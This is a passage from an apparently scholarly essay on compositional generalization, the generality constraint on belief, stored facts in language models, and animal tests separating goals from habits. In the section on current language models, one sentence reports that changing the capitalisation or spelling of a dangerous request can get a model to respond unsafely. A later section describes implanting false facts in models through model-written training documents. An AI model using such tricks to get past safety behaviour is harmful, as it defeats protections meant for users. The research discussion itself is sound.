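Jabbar and colleagues call a test fair if the training data determine the right generalization. English adjectives show how data can fail to do this. Most can go either after the verb or before the noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but nobody says "the asleep cat". A learner that had seen an adjective only after the verb could not tell whether it could also go before the noun. Likewise, a network that applies "on the table" only to grammatical objects has learned a rule that fits all of its training data. A network with reusable parts could easily learn that rule too, so failing the test is weak evidence that a network lacks such parts. Pruthi and colleagues connect their experiments to similar earlier findings that training must include each operation, at least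 occasionally, in each position where the test will need it.

Kim and Smolensky defend the hard task with experiments on people, published in 2024. Adults learned an invented language in which adjectives described only objects, and then used adjectives to describe subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues answer that adults bring a lifetime of language to the experiment, so the right comparison is with a network that has had pretraining, which is earlier training on a large body of general text. They tested one such network, T5, on the hard task, and it scored 76%. Their reply seems reasonable, but T5's pretraining text almost certainly included subjects like "the cake on the table", so only the translation into formulas was new to T5.

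Vegner and colleagues recommend grading tests on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles a new sentence only if each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions where they never appeared, including inside embedded clauses. By this standard, interpreting Paula as a subject is a test of strong systematicity, because Paula was never a subject in training. Yet the network passed by treating Paula as one more name, so even a pass at the top of the scale does not show how a network achieved it.

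### Current language models

Large language models have moved beyond the networks of 2018. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They conclude that a gap in compositionality remains between networks and people but is "smaller than ever before". They also report failures that look piecemeal. For example, changing the capitalisation or spelling of a dangerous request can lead a model to respond unsafely.

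In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested five language models and 32 people on questions like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" Each question came with a list of the relationships among six people. In one version the answer was a person, such as Felicia, and in the other it was a formula, friend(parent(amber)). On questions that chained two relationships, the models averaged 93% and the people 77%. The models' average fell to 82% on questions that chained five.

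People did better at naming the person (83%) than at writing the formula (71%), while the models, over questions of all lengths, did better on formulas (95%) than on persons (80%). One reason may be that a model can write the formula in English without using the list of relationships, by rearranging the words of the question and adding brackets. To name the person, it has to use the structure of the phrase to look something up in the list. The models included GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which newer systems have long overtaken, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

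In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found that models' task scores don't always match what their internal representations contain. They tested twelve older open models on inferences from an adjective and a noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes consistently recovered the right answer more often than chance, and did about equally well for small models, larger ones and models with extra training to follow instructions. The models' own answers were erratic. On a related test with phrases like "alleged thief", one LLaMA 2 model scored 78 out of 100 without instruction training and 18 with it.

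Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the test with the elephant. On the measure used, a model that always gave the same answer would get this score on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, so these five may have been answering without regard to the question. Probe results don't establish that the models knew the answers and failed to give them, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may work out part of the answer itself. And as Dhar and colleagues say, finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

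*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports that language models are still unreliable at combining familiar skills, even though they can solve tasks beyond human ability. The paper's remedy is a harness, a program around the model that controls which text the model receives. In the harness that worked best, a long document stays outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to another copy of a language model, and combines the results.

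Zhang and colleagues trained an open model on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the best harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores in training. Without one, the model often did better in training but improved less on the long tasks. The harness also helped the model transfer a strategy between subjects, for example from sorting Twitter posts by stance to finding errors in transcripts of language models.

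Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that each call gives the model a short input of a familiar kind, even when the task as a whole is new. The model has learned a reusable plan, which it writes as code, but the code does much of the combining. A tester who had only the finished product could easily credit the network with all of the combining. Many language models now work inside harnesses, so anyone making a claim about reusable representations has to specify whether it concerns the network or the whole system.

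### Inside a network that passes

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is success on the right pattern of new combinations, from representational systematicity, which concerns how the network's internal states are structured. Most benchmarks measure only behaviour. Researchers can sometimes get evidence about the internal states by tracing a circuit, a set of connected components that is enough to produce the behaviour.

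Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, did this for a small transformer that they had trained on a similar task with letters and colours. It was right on 94% of new problems. Suppose that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that the only example of the rule S is that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The network must answer "A S B". Its circuit works in three stages:

1. It links each colour in the example to the position of its letter. Pink belongs to the third symbol and blue to the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
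2. It links the colours in the new question to positions in the same way, so red is first and blue is third.
3. It outputs the new colours in the order of the pattern, which gives blue, red, blue.

Tang and colleagues checked this account by swapping the position information for A and B while the network was running. The component that selects the next colour then selected the wrong one, as they had predicted, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. They attribute the remaining accuracy to other components that do similar jobs. A larger network with different settings developed a similar circuit.

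This directly supports the inference from recombination to reusable parts, at least in one small network. The circuit keeps positions separate from the colours that fill them, much as Smolensky's scheme separates roles from fillers. But someone who saw only the network's answers might have guessed wrongly about what the parts were. Tang and colleagues found no stored representation of the rule, only a method for copying its pattern from the example. When they wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, because the circuit works only if the rule symbol comes second. They leave open whether large language models contain similar circuits.

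### "Held out" from what?

Tang and colleagues generated all of their network's training data, so they could make sure the test problems were new. Researchers rarely know whether test problems are new to a model trained on much of the internet. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they have trained themselves.

Researchers publish their benchmarks, so a model may have trained on the questions and answers in the test. Even if it has not, its training data may contain the supposedly new combinations. For example, a noun that occurs only as a subject in the COGS training sentences surely appears as an object somewhere on the web. Dhar and colleagues think the simple English of the older benchmarks is probably already in the training data of large models, and consider these benchmarks a poor fit for such models.

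Researchers can rule out memorised answers by using a test published after the model was trained. The paper on T5 appeared in October 2019 and COGS a year later, so Jabbar and colleagues could safely assume that T5 had not trained on the COGS answers. However, T5 may still have seen the same sentence structures in training.

Another way to reduce contamination is to use arbitrary symbols. In half of their questions, Evelo and colleagues replaced the names and relationships with letters. Amber might be h, for example, and "friend" might be x. The answer to the question about Amber's parent's friend then became x(k(h)), which no model is likely to have seen with those meanings. The models' average fell from 95% to 80%, and it was lowest, at 66%, when they had to name the person. Part of the drop may have occurred because familiar words helped the models in the English version. But people also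 found the letters harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone. Using letters also doesn't hide the form of the problem, and nested formulas like x(k(h)) are common in computer code.

Lake and Baroni's method of giving the words new meanings in every language works in a similar way, and it also lets the tester generate as many new items as needed. This matters because their network got a perfect score on the original ten phrases, and its failures appeared only when retests added 100 more, some of them only one word different. Griffiths and colleagues also want tests to compare people and machines on even terms, and to record their errors, reaction times and uncertainty as well as their accuracy.

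### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a person's ability, from performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. Vegner and colleagues treat representational systematicity as a competence and a test score as a performance. The score is evidence of the competence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the test.

Passing a test supports the claim that a network can recombine the parts tested, over the range of combinations tested. To infer that the network also has reusable representations, we have to rule out other ways of passing. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In one task, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal could reason about sameness, but later experiments found that some animals were only responding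 to how varied the items were. SCAN may have a similar weakness, since Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score. If a test has no such shortcut, a pass is good evidence of reusable representations, and a circuit study can confirm that the network has them. Vegner and colleagues add that a network that passed without such representations would be a major discovery, because it would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

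When a network passes a test only partly, the pattern of its errors matters more than its average score. On Goodale and Mascarenhas's 100 phrases, the network was always right on about half and always wrong on a quarter, which a single average would have hidden. If errors become more common as phrases get longer, the network may have the ability but lack the capacity to use it on long inputs, as people do with deeply nested sentences. Errors that depend on whether a disc is yellow or green suggest instead that the network has not fully separated the rule from the colours.

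A failure on a fair test may mean that the network has no reusable parts, or that it has them but cannot use them in that task. Vegner and colleagues compare the second case to a young child who understands that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to show it. They describe a transformer, studied by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2024, whose internal activity contained the variables it needed for a new set of tasks. It still failed those tasks unless the researchers added a component that received the variables directly. The format of the answers can also cause failures. ReCOGS keeps the meanings of the COGS formulas but removes irrelevant symbols and some misleading patterns. The same networks did better on some structural tests as a result, though scores stayed near zero on the test with sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

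Limits on performance can't explain every failure, though. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that limited memory does not explain why Lake and Baroni's network could not learn to repeat a disc once, since no answer could be shorter. Anyone who credits a failing network with a hidden ability should be able to say what is blocking it and predict that removing the obstacle will improve performance. Lake's suggestion about the order of the examples was a prediction of this kind, and it was partly right. Shuffling them raised accuracy, but only from 46% to 64%.

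## Whether having a belief requires being able to recombine its parts

Lake and Baroni's network could get a phrase right and then fail when a single word changed. Whether such a failure counts against a system having beliefs depends on whether a believer must be able to recombine the parts of what it believes. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that every thinker must be able to do this.

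Evans's generality constraint has two parts. Someone who can think that a is F must have the concepts to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. They must also be able to think that b is F, for every object b they can think about. So anyone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is tall can also think that John is tall and that Mary is happy. They need not believe these things, or ever have a reason to consider them.

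Evans argued that thinking that John is happy uses two abilities, the ability to think about John and the ability to think of something as happy. The first ability also helps explain how the same person can think that John is sad. If the person could use it only to think that John is happy, there would be no reason to count two abilities instead of one. Evans did not infer from this that thoughts consist of symbols in the brain. He considered being able to recombine thoughts in this way necessary for thinking at all, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn considered it an empirical fact about creatures that think.

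### Strong and weak versions

Evans's version is strong, because it covers every suitable combination of the thinker's concepts. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, accepts only a weak version. If a creature can think Fa, it must be able to think Fb for *some* other object b, and Ga for *some* other property G. Otherwise, Carruthers says, we would have no good reason to believe that the thought has parts.

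The strong version demands far more than the weak one. A mind with concepts of ten objects and ten properties must be able to form all 100 combinations to satisfy the strong version. It could satisfy the weak version with only 20 if its concepts fell into five groups, each with two objects and two properties, and it could combine them freely within each group but never between groups. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) also criticises the arguments for a strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

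Philosophers also disagree about what the constraint applies to. Evans applied it to thinkers and everything they can think. *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck 2011) applies it to particular mental states, and concludes that a state that can't recombine in the required ways has nonconceptual content, meaning it represents something without using concepts. On this reading, some of a creature's states could meet the constraint while others don't. A state that fails the constraint could still be a belief unless all beliefs are made of concepts, which is a further claim.

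### Is Caesar a prime number?

"Caesar is a prime number" is grammatical, but many philosophers regard it as meaningless. Evans allowed for this by requiring only that thinkers be able to combine properties with objects of a suitable kind. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues against this exception. Absurd sentences still have consequences. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, then some number crossed the Rubicon. Hearers use such consequences to interpret metaphors. When Macbeth calls life a walking shadow, the audience gathers that it is brief and insubstantial. Camp sees no good reason to deny that sentences with consequences can be true or false.

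According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, philosophers have explained the oddity of sentences like "Caesar is a prime number" by appealing to grammar, meaning or how people use language. If the oddity comes only from use, the sentence expresses a coherent thought that nobody has any reason to assert, as Camp's view would suggest. If it comes from meaning, the sentence may not express a thought at all, and a thinker's inability to think that Caesar is a prime number would not be a limitation. An opponent of Camp could also say that the audience understands Macbeth by comparing life with shadows, without entertaining the literal thought.

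Even if Camp is right about competent human thinkers, it is hard to see why every belief should require the ability to combine concepts across categories. Suppose the courier robot cannot represent corridor 3 as being inside parcel 2. It can still use its record that corridor 3 is blocked to go round the barrier. Its failure to combine these concepts is therefore weak evidence against belief. The evidence would be stronger if the robot could represent corridor 3 as blocked but not as open.

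### Bees and wasps

In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) asks whether the female Australian digger wasp has the concept of three body lengths. The wasp builds a tower with a bell on top to protect her eggs, and she starts on the bell when the tower is three of her own body lengths high. Her behaviour is too rigid to suggest that she has the concept. She can't make a minor repair, and she doesn't adjust if an experimenter makes the tower useless by burying it in sand. Carruthers thinks this may be perception without thought.

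Honeybees are more flexible. Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them somewhere else and followed them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder. They then circled for a while before flying straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then to the hive. Carruthers infers that the bees had a map-like memory from which they could calculate a new route.

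In another experiment, James and Carol Gould trained one group of bees to feed on a boat in the middle of a lake and another to feed on the shore, at the same distance from the hive. When the sugar became much stronger in both places, both groups returned to the hive and danced to advertise it. Many bees that followed the dances flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake. As the Goulds moved the boat closer to the far shore, more bees flew to it. The bees seemed to combine the location in the dance with their memory of that place. Bees can also apply a rule learned with one sense to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes bees that learned to choose the corridor with the same colour as the entrance, and then chose the one with the same smell when smells replaced colours.

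These bees appear to satisfy the weak constraint, since they can represent food in different places and different things about one place. But nothing suggests that they can combine every concept they have. Carruthers attributes humans' ability to do so to creative supposition, which first appears in pretend play, as when a child supposes that a banana is a telephone. Supposition would have been useful only to creatures that could already form beliefs, draw inferences and make plans. So if Carruthers is right, creatures had beliefs before any of them could combine all their concepts.

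A defender of Evans can reply that this story assumes that the earlier states were beliefs, which is what it is meant to prove. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that bees do not satisfy the generality constraint and that Carruthers has not shown that they have concepts. However, denying that bees have concepts does not explain their flights. Carruthers considers whether a bee might have a separate mechanism for each kind of behaviour, and objects that there would have to be at least five, each repeating the same demanding calculations. That makes separate mechanisms unlikely, though not impossible. If a bee has one record of where the food is and uses it for several purposes, the record represents how things are and guides action. The weak constraint seems to be enough for belief in that sense.

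### The sense of quantity

People and many animals can judge roughly how many things they see without counting. Beck argued in 2012 that the states behind these judgements do not recombine freely. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, explains the argument with a study of six-month-old infants by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke. Infants used to seeing 8 dots looked longer when 16 appeared, but not when 12 did. Infants used to 16 dots did not react reliably to 12 either. Infants seem able to represent 8 as fewer than 16, and 12 as fewer than 24, because each pair differs by a ratio of 1:2. But they seem unable to represent 12 as fewer than 16, although that thought uses only parts of the other two.

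Clarke replies that Beck's argument assumes there is a ratio beyond which telling two numbers apart becomes impossible. The evidence suggests instead that accuracy declines smoothly as the numbers get closer. Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda found that adults could tell 50 from 51 at better than chance over enough trials. A model in which accuracy declines smoothly predicted the answers of 398 of their 410 participants significantly better than a model in which people give up on hard comparisons and guess.

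A small experiment can easily miss a weak ability. Suppose someone picks the larger of two collections correctly 55% of the time. Over 20 trials, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so 55% looks like luck. Over 400 trials, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, so 55% is two standard deviations above chance.

The adult results cannot prove that infants or pigeons have no sharp cutoff in performance, but another study found that infants also improve smoothly as the ratio gets easier. Clarke's explanation, that noise makes close comparisons unreliable, now looks better than the claim that some comparisons are unthinkable. Clarke notes that Beck has since acknowledged the problem.

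### A mind that can think aRb but not bRa

A mind might be able to think that John loves Mary, that Peter loves Susan and that John fears Mary, but not that Mary loves John. This mind would violate Evans's constraint, but not necessarily Carruthers's. Carruthers requires that a creature that can think aRb can also think cRd for some c and d, and aSb for some other relation S, but he doesn't require that it can think bRa.

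Someone who sides with Evans will ask why a mind that can think "John loves Mary" can't think "Mary loves John." Perhaps it has no general concept of Mary and represents her only as someone others have feelings about. If so, "John loves Mary" would be a misleading translation of its thought, which would have narrower content than our sentence.

The mind's inferences help decide between these possibilities. If it learns that Mary is the new doctor and concludes that John loves the new doctor, and it also uses "Mary" in thoughts about where she is or what she owns, then it has a fairly general concept of Mary with an odd gap in its use. If it uses "Mary" only in thoughts about who loves or fears her, the narrower translation is better. Either way, the mind may have a belief, and the missing combination mainly makes it unclear how we should describe that belief.

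### Beliefs have to be available for inference

Recombination also occurs in processes that hardly anyone would call belief. The visual system can assign many different depths to each patch of a scene, so location and depth can vary independently, yet most of its calculations are isolated from the rest of a person's thinking. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states subdoxastic, meaning they help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

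In an experiment, Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to float in front of the rest or lie behind it. The viewers believed what they saw but could not say why it looked that way, even though some state in their visual systems had registered the shift. Similarly, speakers of a language can recognise a sentence as ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

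Stich thinks such states lack two features of ordinary beliefs. People can usually become conscious of a belief and report it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help a person infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining may infer that the match is off, the washing is wet or the bus will be late. The visual system's record of a shifted dot does not support such a range of conclusions. Stich does not require people to draw every valid inference, which nobody does.

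A person can have conscious access to a state without using it in inference. A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is conscious of a grammatical principle and disposed to judge that it is true. They also believe that if the principle is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but they have no inclination to draw that conclusion. On Stich's inferential test the state is not a belief, however readily the person affirms it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say and the states behind what they do both meet such tests imperfectly, so the tests don't justify favouring what people say. This is a good reason to treat availability for inference as a matter of degree.

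### Facts stored in language models

A language model can take a fact from its prompt or store it in its weights during training. Researchers can train a model on an invented fact, so that they know exactly how the model was exposed to it, and then check where else the fact has an effect.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models often can't reverse a fact they learned in one order, a failure they named the reversal curse. They invented people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 on many rewordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from a new wording of the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model given the description rated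 the right name no more probable than a random one. The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

The reversal curse is a failure of inference more than a violation of the generality constraint. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Daphne Barrington" describe the same fact, whereas "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" describe different ones. Berglund and colleagues also pointed out that models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast in a later model, which reversed facts very well when they were all in its prompt but badly after ordinary training on them. The difference largely disappeared when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the facts.

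Researchers have also asked models to combine two stored facts without writing out any reasoning. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions like "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" Even when the models answered both component questions correctly, they got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower in larger models. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the type of answer linking the two facts. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs they could recall separately when the link was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

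A transformer processes its input through a fixed series of layers, which may explain some of these failures. The model has to find the birthplace before it can look up the calling code. Eden Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes identify this middle fact only after the layers that could have used it. When the researchers copied the later activity back into an earlier layer, they could recover the right answer in more than half of the failures for some models. Writing down the middle fact has a similar effect, because the fact is then available from the first layer onwards.

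Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the answers from the web. One document might say whom a fictional person married, and another where the spouse was born. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts from separate documents, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Newer models do better with real facts. Ryan Greenblatt reported at the start of 2026 that recent models could answer many two-step questions and some three-step ones without written reasoning.

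### When a stored fact changes

If someone learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, they should also stop recommending it to visitors in Paris. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested whether edited models make adjustments like this. They used methods that replace one stored fact with another by changing selected numbers inside a network. With the best methods, the model GPT-J produced more than 90% of the new facts when asked directly, but correctly answered fewer than 10% of the multi-step questions that depended on them. Before editing, it answered about 43% of those questions correctly using the old facts.

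After these edits, the model would state the new fact but fail to use it, so the fact was isolated in much the same way as the grammatical principle in the essay on Stich. But this may be due more to the editing methods than to the model. The methods changed how the network responded to a particular subject and relation, and left unchanged everything else it had learned that depended on the old fact.

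In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared several methods of implanting facts in a model and measured what they called belief depth. They tested whether an implanted fact affected related tasks, such as numerical estimates several steps away from it, whether the model kept to the fact when challenged, and whether the network's internal activity resembled its activity for facts learned normally. Direct editing did poorly. Training on many model-written documents that treated the fact as true often worked well, and the implanted facts then behaved much like ordinary knowledge, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

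### What a failure shows

Depending on the case, a model that fails one of these tests might have no belief about the fact, a belief with narrower content, or a belief it cannot retrieve in that situation.

The two-step failures that Biran and colleagues could repair look like faults in retrieval, because the network had both facts and used them correctly once the first was available early enough. People have similar trouble when they know the alphabet but have to recite it from the start to find the letter before Q. The reversal curse is harder to explain as a retrieval fault. People who can't recall a name can often pick it out from a list, but giving GPT-3 a description did not make the right name any more probable. The trained model had learned to follow one phrase reliably with another and little else, so calling this a belief about who directed the film overstates its content.

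Models can combine and reverse the same kinds of fact when they appear in a prompt, so the failure is specific to the stored state. It doesn't show that GPT-3 had no beliefs of any kind or that it lacked the concept of a director. Stich's requirement suits this case because it applies to one state at a time and allows for degrees. A fact that affects estimates, plans and answers to questions in both directions is a better candidate for a belief than one that appears only in response to a familiar question.

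The weak generality constraint and some availability for inference both seem necessary for a belief with structured content, but the strong constraint does not. If a system cannot produce a new combination, that combination may lie outside the range of its concepts, or it may be just inside that range but hard to reach, as telling 50 dots from 51 is for adults.

### Supposing is not believing

A state can meet both requirements without being a belief. For example, a child supposes that a banana is a telephone, dials, and talks as if Grandma has answered. The child can recombine the parts of this supposition, for instance by supposing that the banana is a boat, and can draw inferences from it. Yet the child doesn't believe that the banana is a telephone. According to Carruthers, creative supposition is also what lets people combine any concept with any other, so the strongest performance on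 a test of generality may come from states that are not beliefs. In a 2009 chapter, Carruthers even calls some distinctively human thoughts "mere faux-thoughts" by comparison with those we share with animals.

Imagination raises the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who looks down a railway track, closes their eyes and pictures the rails meeting in the distance, without believing that they meet.

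Roi Cohen and colleagues found a similar case in language models in 2023, when they tested whether editing one fact in a model also changed related facts. The method that scored best left the network unchanged and simply put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". The model could then work out many of the fact's consequences, as a novelist might, but this gave no reason to think that it believed the fact. Slocum and colleagues later found that simple prompting did not implant facts deeply.

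A supposition usually guides only some of a person's inferences and actions. A child in a pretend phone call infers that Grandma is on the line but doesn't wait for her to arrive after she promises to visit. A person who imagines the rails meeting still expects the train to get through. To tell a belief from a supposition, we have to find out what the system relies on when it acts outside the pretense or imagined scene.

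## Telling goals apart from beliefs, habits and instructions

What a system relies on when it acts depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. A test that only recombines words or skills reveals little about those goals. A test for goals has to combine what the system takes to be true with what it is trying to bring about.

### A false report about corridor 3

Suppose the courier robot's engineers feed it a false sensor reading that shows corridor 3 as blocked when all five corridors are clear. The instruction on its slip is to take a parcel to room 4, which it usually reaches through corridor 3. If the robot makes a detour, the detour must depend on what it has recorded about the corridor, because there is no actual barrier. The false reading should make no difference on a trip to a room that the robot normally reaches through corridor 1.

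Now suppose the robot also has a second kind of errand, which is to find the barrier and photograph it:

| Errand | Reading: corridor 3 blocked | Reading: corridor 5 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to room 4 | Makes a detour | Drives through corridor 3 |
| Photograph the barrier | Drives to corridor 3 | Drives to corridor 5 |

The same false record keeps the robot out of corridor 3 on one errand and sends it there on the other. An observer would need to know both the reading and the errand to predict where the robot would go. The engineers could train the robot on three of these cases and test it on the fourth, photographing corridor 3. A robot that had only learned to avoid corridor 3 whenever the sensor indicated it would fail that test.

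### Many pairs of belief and desire fit one action

An observer who did not know about the false reading might say that the robot knew corridor 3 was clear and wanted to take the long way round. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, describes the general problem that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we assume something about what it thinks, and vice versa. If we are free to choose a new belief and desire for every action, we can explain anything. Perhaps the animal climbed the tree because it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top. Such explanations don't help us predict what it will do next.

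Bennett's solution restricts both the beliefs and the desires we may attribute to an animal. Its beliefs must vary systematically with what it can sense. Its basic desires must stay the same or change slowly, unless we can observe a reason for a sudden change, such as a large meal. Together, the beliefs and desires must fit everything the animal does. If the courier really wanted to take the long way round, it should also do so on days when the sensor reports nothing unusual.

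An animal with a goal does whatever it thinks will achieve it, so variety in behaviour is important evidence of a goal. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that calls out whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky. The patch may trigger the call directly, or the animal may want its group to be safe and think that it sees a predator. Suppose dozens of different sights, sounds and smells produce the same call, and all they have in common is that each is evidence of a predator nearby. One belief and one goal would then explain calls that would otherwise need dozens of separate triggers.

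The rule about steady desires can still apply to language models, even though a new prompt can change what a model pursues from one moment to the next, because we can observe the prompt, just as we can observe the animal's large meal. An observer who reads the prompt can treat the instructed goal as known and work out from the model's behaviour what the model takes to be true. Goals that the prompt doesn't mention are harder to identify, and for these Bennett's rule requires evidence from many situations.

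### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them. An action meets the *belief criterion* if there is evidence that the animal knows how the action is related to its outcome. It meets the *desire criterion* if there is evidence that the animal wants that outcome. A rat's lever press meets both if the rat presses because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it.

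The main alternative to a goal is a habit, a learned link between a situation and an action that involves no expectation of the outcome. A rat with a habit presses a lever because it sees the lever, and in ordinary conditions it behaves just like a rat with a goal. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, point out that evolution makes behaviour suit an animal's normal environment whether or not the animal has reasons for it. To tell the two apart, researchers therefore have to change the normal relationship between actions and outcomes. They have to do the same with a trained AI model, because training can make its actions suit the training situations without giving it a goal.

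### Making the food less attractive

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion by making an outcome less attractive and checking whether the animal then does less to get it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the first experiment of this kind, in which Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, after the rats had eaten pellets. Other rats received pellets and injections at separate times. The rats that had been ill after eating pellets ate fewer of them. When Adams and Dickinson returned all the rats to the lever, these rats also pressed it less, although they had never been ill after pressing it.

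The lever produced no food during the final test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, and even a habit would have weakened. Without food, a rat could reduce its pressing only by combining what it had learned earlier about the lever with what it had later learned about the pellets. This would be a new combination of a belief and a desire, which training had never rewarded or punished.

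Rats that have practised for a long time often keep pressing after devaluation. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training made habits dominant in this way. They compare this to a driver who has come to change gear without thinking and then has trouble in a country where people drive on the other side of the road. So an action can start as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit without looking any different to an observer.

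Balleine and colleagues tested whether rats have to taste the food again before they act on its lower value. Their first experiment had four stages:

1. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order to get water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half did the reverse.
2. In one 30-minute session, the same two actions earned them a sugar solution.
3. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after this session. The other eight received it six hours later, which earlier experiments had shown does not put rats off the sugar.
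4. The next day, all the rats could use the chain and the lever for 30 minutes, but neither produced anything.

Before the injections, the two groups had worked at nearly the same rate. In the final test, the rats with the early injection performed the second action less than the others, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them could then drink the sugar solution again. These rats performed the first action less than those that had drunk only water, but the groups did not differ on the second.

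Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. They attribute the second action, which came just before the reward, to Pavlovian learning, in which a signal for food attracts an animal whether or not approaching it achieves anything. The first action depended on how much the rat valued the sugar, which the rat had to learn by tasting it. This account also helps explain Robert Rescorla's earlier, conflicting finding that rats did not need to taste the food again. His rats could reach the food without pushing a panel, so their lever presses came closer to the reward.

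A drop after devaluation therefore does not by itself prove that an animal has met both criteria. The second action may have declined only because a signal for sugar had become less attractive.

### Breaking the link between action and food

To test the belief criterion, experimenters change what the action achieves and leave the food as attractive as before. In one method, called contingency degradation, they keep rewarding the action but also give the animal the same food when it does nothing. The animal is still hungry, but the food no longer depends on what it does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals then perform the action less.

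An omission test goes further by making the action prevent the food from arriving. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat acting out of habit will keep pressing the lever, while a rat pursuing food will stop. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food and had begun to peck at the signal. In the omission test, each peck cancelled the food, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

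Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might continue an action because it still had some evidence that the action worked. They mentioned an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a food bowl moved away from chicks that approached it and towards chicks that backed away. The chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to keep them believing that approaching a bowl leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this cannot explain the pigeon's cycle. The pigeon went back to pecking after getting food *without* pecking, which should have weakened any belief that pecking was useful.

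The two kinds of test are most informative together:

| What controls the action | The food loses its value | The action prevents the food |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The action continues | The action continues, at least at first |
| Attraction to a signal for food | The action declines | The action keeps returning |
| A belief about its effect and a desire for the food | The action declines | The action stops |

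*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports an experiment in which some rats received a drug that may have interfered with their memory of what the lever did. These rats still responded to the value of the food but no longer responded normally to changes in what their action achieved. Rats that received salt water instead responded to both. The drugged rats appeared to meet the desire criterion, but attraction to signals for food could explain their behavior.

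### Objections to the tests

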